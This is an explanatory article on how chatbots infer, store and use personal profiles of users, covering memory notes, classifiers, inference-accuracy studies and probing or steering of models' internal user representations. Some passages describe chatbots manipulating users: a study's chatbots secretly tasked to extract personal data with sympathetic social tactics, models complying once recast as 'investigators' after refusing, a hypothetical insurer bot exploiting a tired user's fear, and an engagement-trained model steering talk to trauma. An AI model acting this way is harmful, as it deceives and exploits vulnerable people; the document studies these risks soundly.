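# Dual Use of User Profiling by Conversational AI

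## What is user profiling by a chatbot, and why is it dual use?

User profiling by a chatbot means inferring facts about a user from what they write and how they use the service, and sometimes storing those facts for later. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. People use them for help with recipes and spreadsheets, but also with grief, medication and distress, so a profile can include things they have told nobody else. Profiling is dual use because the same inference that a provider uses to protect someone in distress can also help somebody exploit that person. The term comes from export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military applications.

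On Monday, a hypothetical user named Ruth asks a chatbot for directions to work and adds that she avoids a certain road junction. On Wednesday she mentions that she is awake at 4 a.m. again. On Saturday she asks whether she can take ibuprofen with sertraline, an antidepressant. To answer, the chatbot only needs to tell her that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that she should check with a pharmacist first. But a model that has all three messages could also infer that she has been in a crash at that junction, that she has insomnia, and that a doctor is treating her for depression. Inferring unstated facts like these from what a person wrote or did is called attribute inference.

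Any of these guesses could be wrong. Doctors also prescribe sertraline for panic disorder and post-traumatic stress, the junction may just have roadworks, and Ruth may be asking on behalf of her mother. Together, though, the clues are stronger evidence than any single message. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose the odds that a user has recently been in a serious crash are 1 to 50. If people who have been in one are ten times as likely as others to write about avoiding a junction, Monday's message moves the odds to 1 to 5. If broken sleep and antidepressants are each twice as common after a crash, Ruth's later messages that week move the odds to 4 to 5, which is nearly even. This estimate is a little too high because it treats the clues as independent, and people who sleep badly are more likely to take antidepressants anyway.

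*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disclosure from exposure. Disclosure is what a user explicitly tells the chatbot. Exposure is everything that someone could learn about her from the conversation, whether or not she stated it. Ruth disclosed a junction, an hour of the night and the name of a drug. Her exposure includes those, the crash, the insomnia and the depression, and probably also the town she lives in and the fact that she drives to work. Wang and colleagues point out that exposure is hard for users to anticipate because the signals accumulate over many turns. Ruth can decide what to disclose, but how much she exposes depends on the skill of whoever reads the transcript, and a better model next year could infer more from the same messages.

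### How a language model reads a conversation

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines tokens as the smallest units a language model processes, which can be single characters, pieces of words or whole words. The model estimates how likely each possible token is to come next.

When Ruth sends a message, the service combines the provider's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, any notes it holds from previous conversations, and her new question into one long text for the model. The model converts every token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates each token's list based on the tokens before it, so the numbers for "sertraline" come to depend on the sleepless nights mentioned earlier in the text. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one,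 adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

The lists of numbers in the middle are the model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in the brain, and they are similarly hard to interpret just by looking at them. Information about who is writing helps a model predict how a conversation continues, so training can lead the model to encode such information in its activations, even though no engineer sets aside a place for "depressed" or "had a crash". This encoded information is called a latent user model.

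### Where a profile can exist

A user profile is any set of attributes attached to a user. It can exist in the model's activations, in stored text, or in scores that separate programs produce.

The latent user model is the most short-lived. It arises while the model processes the text, and the provider's computers can discard it after the reply. Providers do keep part of the computation for a while, because repeating it costs money. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models calculate intermediate states that let them refer back to earlier tokens, and its servers can cache these states in case the same opening text comes in again. The cache lasts at least 30 minutes for recent models, or at least 12 hours if the developer pays more, and can last up to 24 hours for some older models. Ruth cannot see the activations her messages produce, and neither can a business that rents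 the model over the internet, since it normally gets only text back. The provider can see them, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are free to download. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) used open-weight models because its analysis needed the intermediate states.

The short life of activations gives Ruth only limited protection, because as long as the transcript is kept, a model can reread it and rebuild much the same picture of her in seconds.

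ChatGPT keeps chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them. ChatGPT also has a memory, made up of notes about the user that it stores and reuses in later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that these notes are stored separately from the chats they came from, so if Ruth deletes Saturday's conversation, a note that she takes sertraline can remain. If she deletes the note too, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days. She can open and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary does not cover everything.

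Such notes can be very detailed. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its notes on him, and Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* reproduces long extracts. The notes place him in Half Moon Bay, California, and describe him as an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans. They also say that he expects practical content underneath a playful tone, and list 9 of his last 121 messages as bad "interaction quality". Willison had told ChatGPT about the pelicans, whereas the point about his tone is an inference, but the notes present both as facts about him.

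OpenAI also writes safety summaries, which its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short, temporary notes on earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI can still use context for safety in rare, high-risk situations when memory is off.

Scores come from classifiers, programs that sort a conversation or an account into categories. Anthropic runs a small AI model over active conversations on Claude.ai to detect talk of suicide or self-harm, including in fiction. If the model detects any, the user sees a banner with sources of human help. Other classifiers score a whole account. OpenAI guesses whether a user is under 18 from signals that include the general topics they talk about, the times of day they use the service and the age of the account, according to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Ruth could look up her category in her settings, but she might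 have to show a selfie or an identity document to correct it. For most other scores, the provider sees the score and the user sees at most its effect, such as the banner.

A company can also keep scores longer than the text they were based on. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat for breaching its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Once the text is deleted, nobody can check a user's score against it, even if the classifier misread a joke. This schedule would not automatically apply to someone like Ruth, because a message can set off the crisis banner without breaching any policy.

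### One inference, four uses

Suppose the chatbot's provider now has, in whatever form, the inference that Ruth was in a crash, sleeps badly and takes medication for depression.

The model could use it to reply more gently. OpenAI argues that a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something different after earlier signs of distress. Saturday's question about the two drugs would seem routine from a stranger, but after Ruth's week there is a small chance that she is thinking of harming herself. A careful model would answer her question, leave out anything that could help with an overdose, and ask how she has been sleeping.

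If she then wrote something darker, the same background would be a reason to refer her to a crisis service. OpenAI says ChatGPT directs people to a suicide hotline when they mention suicidal intent, and Anthropic's banner offers services such as the 988 Lifeline or the Samaritans, depending on the country.

An advertising system could take the identical facts and show Ruth a sleep aid at ten past four in the morning, or a law firm that handles road injuries. She might not mind. She might even buy the sleep aid and be glad of it. (Profiling can switch advertising off as well: OpenAI shows no ads on accounts that it predicts belong to someone under 18 and moves to its teen version.)

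Or a company selling car insurance through a chatbot could wait for the same hour, when she is tired and alone, bring up the junction, and tell her that the discount ends at dawn. This tactic uses her fear to pressure her without giving her a better reason to buy.

The same inference that a user is distressed can lead to a gentler reply, a crisis referral or a sales pitch, and who benefits depends on the use. Better detection of distress therefore also makes it easier to find distressed people to sell to, while a rule against drawing the inference would prevent the gentler reply as well as the sales pitch. Poor accuracy is not much of a safeguard, because a kind tone or an advertisement based on a wrong guess has almost no downside, so a hunch is enough for either use. A mistaken crisis referral is worse, since it can alarm or insult a person who only wanted to know about ibuprofen.

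### Who could misuse a profile

The provider is best placed to do it, because it runs the model, stores the text and computes the scores. It would not need to intend harm, since a team with a sales target and access to the memory notes would be enough.

A business that builds a product on the model, such as a companion app or the insurer's sales assistant, usually sees less. It has the conversations in its own product but not the model's activations. But it writes the instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, and it could use them to tell the model to look for signs of loneliness or fear and tailor the pitch to them.

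Advertisers can learn from a conversation without seeing it. If an advertiser targets people with insomnia and Ruth clicks on the ad, the advertiser has reason to think that she has insomnia, even if the provider told it nothing about her.

Outsiders range from a partner who picks up an unlocked phone to professional thieves. Du and colleagues call chat histories rich in private information and describe two ways to get it: side channels, where an attacker exploits indirect traces a system leaves, and exfiltration, where the attacker gets the system to send the data out. The cached states can also leave traces. OpenAI warns developers about cache-hit probing, in which someone submits a guess at another user's text and checks whether it is already cached.

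Finally, a profile could be misused without any person choosing to misuse it. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs over others. If the reward tracks something like time spent in the app, a model could learn that Ruth stays longer when the conversation returns to the crash. No memory note or safety score would need to record this, and the only profile involved would be the one in the model's activations.

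### Contextual integrity

Ruth chose to type the word "sertraline", so one might ask what would be wrong with an advertiser learning it. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy built for such questions, holds that people's privacy is intact when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes such a norm by five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it is passed on (in confidence, with consent, for money). When Ruth tells her pharmacist about the sertraline in confidence, the flow follows the norm. If the pharmacist sells the fact to an insurer, the recipient and the transmission principle change, so the sale breaks the norm even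 though Ruth spoke freely.

Inference complicates this. A company can reply that Ruth gave it the messages, that it holds them lawfully, and that it may infer what it likes from its own data. Nissenbaum rejects the last claim. A fitness company may properly know someone's weight and habits, but if it infers a heart condition from them, the stricter norms for heart conditions still apply, even though the original data were innocuous. She also suggests there may be a sound argument for tighter limits on the original data, given what they reveal. On that view, a remark about a road junction might deserve some of the protection that information about a trauma does.

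It is less clear which setting a chatbot belongs to. Over the week, Ruth used hers as a route planner, a diary and a pharmacy counter, which all have different norms. Wang and colleagues note that users may wrongly assume they have the kind of protection that a therapist owes a patient. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes memory as a temporal version of the same problem, because a detail that was appropriate on Saturday can resurface months later in a conversation about something else. Where there is no settled precedent, Nissenbaum would map the flow of information and then weigh the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the activity. In healthcare, patients who fear where their information will end up may lie to their doctors or stay away, and Ruth, fearing the advertisement, might similarly take the ibuprofen without asking.

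Dual use poses a harder problem. The gentler reply and a pressure tactic by the same provider involve the same sender, recipient, subject and type of information. One could argue that the transmission principle differs, because Ruth shared the information only to get help. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add a sixth parameter, use, and that she is increasingly persuaded it may be necessary. For a company that already holds the profile, use may be the only parameter that separates looking after Ruth from taking advantage of her.

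## How much can a language model infer about a person from conversation?

Language models can infer some facts about people, such as their sex or country, fairly reliably from their writing. The models are much worse at inferring income or whether someone is currently depressed. Published accuracy ranges from over 90% to barely better than chance, partly because researchers count different things as a correct answer.

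### Eight facts from Reddit comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first comprehensive test. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from forums where people tend to reveal things about themselves, and asked nine models to infer eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, relationship status and income. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and had the correct answer in its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

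The human labellers needed about 112 hours for the same profiles. GPT-4 was about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. These savings matter mostly to people who want to profile large numbers of strangers, since someone who wanted to profile one ex-partner could always have read their old posts.

GPT-4's score of 85.5% measures how often it agreed with human labels, some of which may be wrong. Staab and colleagues labelled the Reddit profiles themselves, using a search engine and the forum names, rather than asking the users. They kept only the 1,066 labels they felt quite certain of. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 facts, so the score covers only about a quarter of them, the ones a careful human could already work out.

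Newer models have improved unevenly. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) compared several models on a related task, inferring facts about people from the advertisements they saw. GPT-5 got gender right in 76 of 100 cases, against 60 for the older GPT-4o, but it did no better on political party (25 against 26) or income (11 against 14). A better model can pick up subtler clues, but it cannot find information that is not in the material. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites work that extends inference to personality traits, based on chats.

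### What one conversation exposes

Wang and colleagues built their users from 240 profiles in the National Health Interview Survey, a large US government survey, so that they would know the right answers for certain. The profiles covered 80 people each at low, moderate and serious levels of psychological distress. Each profile had 21 attributes, nine about health (such as depression, counselling and medication) and twelve about matters like age, job and marital status.

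Claude Sonnet 4.6 then played each person in a text chat about their mental health. Its instructions, reviewed by a licensed psychotherapist, were to write briefly, treat personal details as private and deflect when something felt too sensitive. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot and never saw the profile. The conversations averaged 12 user messages. Afterwards GPT-5.4, in a separate role and again without the profile, read each transcript and gave up to three ranked guesses for every attribute it found evidence for.

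Wang and colleagues report that the model guessed at 2,166 of a possible 5,040 attributes (21 for each of 240 conversations), or about nine per conversation. Accuracy, the share of these guesses that were right, was 76.5% for first guesses and 94.3% when any of three guesses could count. The recoverable share of a profile, which is the number of correct answers divided by all 21 attributes, guessed or not, averaged 33% on first guesses and 41% with three.

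So an observer who read one of these conversations would, on average, get about seven of the 21 attributes right and two wrong, and would have no answer for the other twelve. With three guesses at each attribute, the number right rises to about 8.5. (Wang and colleagues call an attribute "disclosed" whenever the model ventured a guess, even if the user never stated it.)

Seven correct answers may be enough to do harm, and the model inferred far more from some conversations. In the worst case, it got 15 attributes right with three guesses at each, which would probably let a colleague identify the person. The attributes described a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree and a child at home, who treats patients in a hospital, has an anxiety disorder and depression, and had counselling in the past year.

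Under the three-guess rule, the model correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes in 239 of 240 conversations, and all six in 108. The rule is too generous here because one attribute, the person's level on the Kessler scale, a questionnaire about psychological distress, has only three possible values. Three guesses will almost always include the right one, and this attribute alone is enough to count 229 of the 239 conversations as successes. The finding mostly holds under a stricter count, though. The model's first guess about the person's mental health conditions was correct in about 222 of the 240 conversations.

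Longer conversations gave the model slightly more to guess at. The correlation was 0.20, so length explains about 4% of the variation. Distress made no measurable difference. With three guesses, the recoverable share was 40% at the low level and 41% at both higher levels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the risk is the same for everyone who talks to a chatbot about their mental health. But their design may have produced this result. The prompt told every simulated user, whatever their distress level, that they were going through a difficult period and that something had been weighing on them, so the low-distress users were also playing people in distress.

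### Simulated users and real ones

A larger problem is that a language model played the users, with their survey answers in its prompt. A model prompted with the words "anxiety disorder" may hint at the condition more clearly than a person would. Wang and colleagues checked for this by running the same inference model on HOPE, a collection of transcripts from real counselling sessions. The model inferred almost the same number of attributes per conversation, 9.03 in the simulated ones and 9.11 in the real ones, but the mix of attributes was very different.

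| Attribute | Model made a guess, simulated chats | Model made a guess, real sessions | First guess right, simulated chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% | 94.9% |
| Level of depression | 85.8% | 27.4% | 72.8% |
| Occupation | 45.0% | 25.9% | 64.8% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% | 100% |

Real clients revealed less about their diagnoses than simulated users did, but more about personal details such as age. If the model guessed as accurately about real clients as about simulated users, the chance that one conversation exposes a person's mental health conditions on the first guess would be about 55%, compared with 92% for simulated users. The chance that it exposes their age would be 76%, compared with 41%. Nobody can check that assumption about accuracy, because HOPE does not record the clients' true attributes. The figures are also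 only a rough guide to conversations with a chatbot, because a therapist asks questions that a chatbot might not.

The survey answers used to check the model's inferences also have limits. They record how people said they were doing, so a model that matches them has recovered a self-report, not a diagnosis. Someone can score high on distress after a bereavement without having any disorder, and someone with well-treated depression can score low.

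Wang and colleagues also studied only single conversations, whereas most people use a chatbot repeatedly. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a small pilot in which models updated profiles of two personas over eight rounds of conversation. Starting from three facts, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 inferred more than 120 attributes and almost never removed one. The models had instructions to keep earlier attributes, which explains some of the growth. But two smaller models with the same instructions dropped 70% to 82% of their attributes from one round to the next, so the growth was also partly due to how the stronger models behave. A profile can grow this way without becoming more accurate.

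Results from real ChatGPT users are more mixed. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described themselves ("as a single mother", for instance) and asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to infer personal attributes from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong guesses and missed cases, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age in four brackets. A simpler program trained on features of the same histories scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model was much better at country and barely better at age. When the language model got country or gender right, it had typically settled on the answer within the first 5% of a user's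 history.

Accuracy differed greatly between groups. The model recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. It misplaced about half of the Pakistani users, often in the United States or Britain. Its written explanations show that it made these errors because it tended to treat technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in something like 3D modelling as a sign of youth. A Brazilian man who writes in Portuguese is therefore easy to profile, while the model may well misidentify a Nigerian woman who writes software. That error gives her a little privacy, but any system that relied on the profile would make wrong assumptions about her.

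Search histories can reveal some traits better than chat histories do. Zaman and Garimella ran the same test on the Google searches and YouTube activity of 212 of the Indian users. ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, while search histories were better for gender, religion and income.

### Inference from advertisements

A model can profile people from the advertisements they see, even if they have written nothing. Chen and colleagues used 435,000 advertisements that Facebook showed to 891 Australians, who had installed a research plugin in their browsers and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. In 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people directly by politics, health or sexual orientation. But its delivery system still learns which people respond to which advertisements, so the advertisements a person sees contain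 information about them.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement in words, summarized what each browsing session suggested about the viewer, and combined the summaries into a profile. It identified gender correctly for about 76% of users. It chose the correct age bracket out of seven for 41%, compared with 15% for random draws from census figures, and the correct political party for about 42%, compared with 20% for random draws. Its accuracy on income was 9%, no better than chance.

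Six human judges looked at the advertisements from 100 sessions and identified gender about as well as the best models. The best model did much better than the judges on education (51% vs. 34%) and employment (53% vs. 38%).

Chen and colleagues worry mainly about browser extensions, such as ad blockers and coupon finders, which already have permission to read the pages a person visits. The same method would work on a chatbot that shows advertisements. If the provider chose Ruth's advertisements based on what it had inferred about her, anyone who could see her advertisements for a few weeks could infer some of the same things without reading her messages.

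### Depression, trauma and suicidal thoughts

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries and found personal health data in 21.3% of them. How accurately a program can infer someone's mental health from such material depends heavily on where the text comes from.

Programs that detect depression from text have done well in published studies, but their accuracy may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, pooled results from 50 studies and found an average accuracy of 80%. On average, the programs caught 76% of the people with depression, and 78% of the people they flagged had it. However, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*,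 warn that many earlier reviews included studies that had no solid evidence of who was depressed. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* reports a similar weakness in research on suicidal thoughts, which relies heavily on English-language posts from Reddit and X. It is much easier to distinguish a post in a depression forum from one in a cooking forum than to tell which of two people asking for a recipe is depressed.

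Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, came closer to the second task. They collected ChatGPT histories from 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada who had also filled in the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. Of these, 195 scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.591, which means that, given a random person from this group and a random person from the rest, it would rank the more depressed one higher 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

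The classifier correctly flagged about 95 of the 195 people with more severe symptoms. It also wrongly flagged about 184 people with milder symptoms or none, so only 34% of its flags were correct, compared with 25% if it had flagged people at random. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that this performance is too weak for screening.

Their classifier counted categories of words, such as pronouns and terms for anxiety, and did not use a language model to judge what people wrote. A strong model that read the whole history might do considerably better, and a provider could also try to read signs of depression from the model's activations. The result does not contradict the much higher figures from Wang and colleagues, whose simulated users had all come to talk about how they felt. Among the real users with higher scores, only 5.7% of conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1% for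 everyone else. Late-night use was also a weak clue, as the higher-scoring group held 14.2% of its conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the rest. Ruth's message at 4 a.m. should therefore shift anyone's estimate only a little.

Models do better when a professional has asked the questions. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models rated 100 items, such as individual symptoms, from the transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with an expert panel on 72% of the items, outperforming 64% of the 108 early-career clinicians who watched the same interviews on video. Three interviews are a small sample, and results depend heavily on the model. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* cites a comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and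 Gemini on written case descriptions, in which accuracy at identifying major depression ranged from near chance to near perfect.

*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* tested 11 models on 678 transcripts of real interviews with 373 people, most of whom were at high risk of psychosis. Llama 3.3 70B correctly flagged 93% of the high-risk cases but also flagged 42% of the others, mostly because it treated ordinary experiences as symptoms. That many false alarms may be tolerable in a clinic where most patients are at high risk. But if 20 of 1,000 chatbot users were at high risk (a hypothetical figure), the same error rates would produce about 19 correct flags and 412 wrong ones.

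The evidence on trauma is thinner and more contradictory. *Can machine learning predict PTSD symptoms from trauma narratives* reports an attempt to predict the severity of children's post-traumatic symptoms from their own accounts of what had happened. The two language models used, RoBERTa and XLNet, are small by current standards, and they did worse than assigning every child the average score. Yet the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a classifier that read mothers' accounts of childbirth, identified 85% of the cases of postpartum PTSD and correctly cleared 75% of the other women. The two tasks differ in many ways, including the age of the writers and whether the program had to give a score or a yes-or-no answer. It may well be easier to infer that Ruth was in a crash than how badly it still affects her.

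Some people never write about what a program is trying to detect. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* examined what teenagers typed on their phones and notes that such methods cannot detect suicidal thoughts in someone who never types about them.

Error rates can also differ between groups of people, depending on the task. The psychosis models performed about equally well across most demographic groups, but their performance differed between interview sites. For depression, *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) cites social media research in which the linguistic signs of depression varied between demographic groups. A program trained on one group may therefore miss depression in another.

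### When the chatbot is set up to ask

In all these studies, the models drew their inferences from existing material, but a chatbot can also steer a conversation to get more information. Staab and colleagues simulated this in 2023. They gave a GPT-4 chatbot the public task of being good company and the hidden task of finding out where users lived, their age and their sex. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users and were told not to reveal these details. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot's top guess was right 59% of the time.

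*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested the idea on 502 people. Each participant was assigned to one of 12 chatbots, which combined four sets of instructions with three open-weight models. Participants believed they were helping with a study of what chatbots are like to use. The researchers told them the real purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

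The benign chatbot simply chatted. The direct one asked for personal information at every turn. The user-benefit chatbot answered the person's question first and then asked. The reciprocal one did the same, but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, assured users of confidentiality and avoided judging them. The models refused when the researchers explicitly told them to collect personal data, but complied when given the role of an investigator or detective building a profile.

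An extraction program then counted the personal details in each conversation. The benign chatbot rarely asked for any, and people gave it almost none. The direct and user-benefit chatbots got the most, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot got less than those two but far more than the benign one. People mentioned age, hobbies and country most often, and health and income less.

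Participants felt that the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and rated them as riskier for their privacy. They trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one, and found its questions just as relevant and justified. Zhan and colleagues call this social strategy the most effective. The claim is wrong if judged only by the amount of data collected, but it makes sense for an attacker who does not want people to notice.

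People probably answered the reciprocal chatbot more truthfully as well. The researchers compared what people told the chatbots with the details they had given the recruitment platform, and confirmed 40 made-up answers. Of these, 33 came from people talking to the direct or user-benefit chatbots and only four from people talking to the reciprocal one, although all three chatbots asked for personal details at similar rates.

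Zhan and colleagues also tested a web form that asked people for personal data in return for a more personalised chat. Only 24% of people filled in any of the form, while over 90% of those who talked to one of the three prying chatbots revealed something. The participants were paid volunteers who knew they were in a university study, so they may have been more open than they would be with an unknown app. But the chatbots ran on small models, and the largest of the three seemed to draw out more than the others without making people noticeably more wary. The trial counted only what people said, not what a model could have inferred from their answers.

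## Do models form an internal picture of the user, and can it be read?

Language models' activations contain information about the user. Researchers can read some of it and change a model's replies by altering it. It is less certain that this information amounts to a picture of a person. The best-known evidence comes from classifiers that predict a user's age or gender from activations with over 90% accuracy, but a 2026 reanalysis found that simple word counts do about as well.

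*From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) gives an example of why people suspected that chatbots form an internal model of the user. In a Portuguese conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. The model may have inferred the user's gender, or it may just have learned that feminine adjectives tend to follow the word "dress". The output alone cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers look at the model's activations.

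### Linear probes and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one attribute from activations. Suppose researchers want to classify a user's socioeconomic status as lower, middle or upper. They run a few thousand conversations through the model and save the activations at one layer for a chosen token, often the last. The saved activations for each conversation are a list of numbers, h. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot that Meta released in 2023, h has 5,120 entries. The researchers then label each conversation with its correct class.

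The probe multiplies h by a table of weights, W, which has one row per class, and adds a constant for each class, b. The result is three scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The whole probe is

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts the probe's parameters, W and b, to give the correct classes as high a probability as possible, and leaves the chatbot unchanged. The researchers then run the probe on conversations kept out of training and count how often the class it rates most probable is correct. Because the probe can only weigh and add numbers already in the model, researchers often take a high score to mean that the model itself represents the attribute.

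Even then, the model may not use the information the probe reads. For example, a probe might recover the number of commas in a message even though nothing in the reply depends on it. Steering tests whether the model uses the information. The researchers take a vector v that points towards one class, such as the row of W for "upper", multiply it by a strength α, and replace h with h + αv while the model writes its reply, leaving the user's words unchanged. If the reply changes as one would expect for a wealthier user, v has a causal effect on behaviour, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show.

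### The Harvard dashboard

In 2024 Yida Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and others at Harvard applied both methods to Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a particular age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained two sets of probes on the resulting conversations. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which reanalysed the data, reports 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. The first set of probes read the activations after an added prompt about the user and was right 94% to 98% of the time. The second set, which the researchers used for steering, read them at the end of the user's message and was right 91% to 96% of the time.

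Steering changed the facts the chatbot gave people as well as its tone. Viégas and Wattenberg show its answers to a user in Boston who asks how to get to Hawaii. The chatbot says that plenty of airlines offer direct or connecting flights when the user's socioeconomic status is set to "middle", but that unfortunately there are no direct flights when it is set to "low".

The researchers then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings next to the chat and let people change them. Viégas and Wattenberg report that people who tried it were extremely interested, and surprised that a chatbot might have such a model of them. Five felt some discomfort, and one disliked the thought of an AI "analyzing who I am behind the screen". Another said that if the user model had always been there, they would rather see it and be able to adjust it. People enjoyed testing the system and found their own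 examples of bias, and they became more distrustful of chatbots. These reactions suggest that most people don't know the profile might exist.

### Stated and suggested identity

A language model playing a woman tends to write what it associates with women, so the Harvard conversations conveyed identity largely through stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, point out that this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes on the model's picture of the user. They instead used templates to write the users' side of 14,000 conversations, so that they could vary what users stated about themselves separately from what their interests suggested.

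Each simulated user either stated a personal detail in the opening message ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or gave none, then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits over six more rounds. Some questions mentioned neutral things such as bread, and others mentioned things that people associate with one group, such as beer with men or miso soup with Asian people. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested three small open-weight models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained their probes only on the opening messages, with an extra class for "no information".

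When users stated their identity and kept to neutral topics, the models mostly retained that identity. The probes on Llama stayed above 90% accurate to the end of the conversation, but those on OLMo fell to 67% for age.

When users did not state their identity, stereotyped topics were often enough to change the probe's classification. The probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations after stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet when the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more of this inference. For example, when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

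Stating an identity reduced the effect of stereotypes but did not always override them. When a user's interests clashed with their stated gender, the probe on Llama read the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The probe on Gemma did worse, reading the stereotyped group more often (56% to 74%) than the stated one (24% to 39%) for non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. When interests and gender clashed, an additional 8% to 26% of Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender. A wrong reading can disadvantage the user, since Neplenbroek and colleagues cite evidence from the Harvard study that a chatbot gives longer and more detailed answers to users it identifies as men.

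In these models, steering was better at replacing a wrong assumption about the user than at removing one. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added the probe's weights for the group the user had stated, that group was the model's most probable choice by the end of the conversation in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. They also tried steering towards "no information" for users who had stated nothing, but this mostly backfired, and the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

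### Questioning the activations in words

Researchers must train a new linear probe for every attribute, and they usually train it on people's true attributes, so it may miss the model's wrong assumptions. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tried to fix both problems in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They aimed to extract the model's "revealed belief", the user attribute that its answers imply. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

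Choi and colleagues built two datasets, SynthSys and SelfDescribe, and borrowed a third, PRISM. SynthSys, the largest, covers 80 user attributes and pairs a background instruction to the model with a question from the user. The instruction might state that the user exercises a few times a month, and the question might be how many calories to eat per day. They kept only pairs where the model's answer reflected the attribute, which left about 79,000 for Llama 3.1 8B and 110,000 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. SelfDescribe started as 4,000 first-person descriptions that hint at someone's gender, country, occupation or religion. PRISM contains real conversations between chatbots and people who had filled in a survey about themselves.

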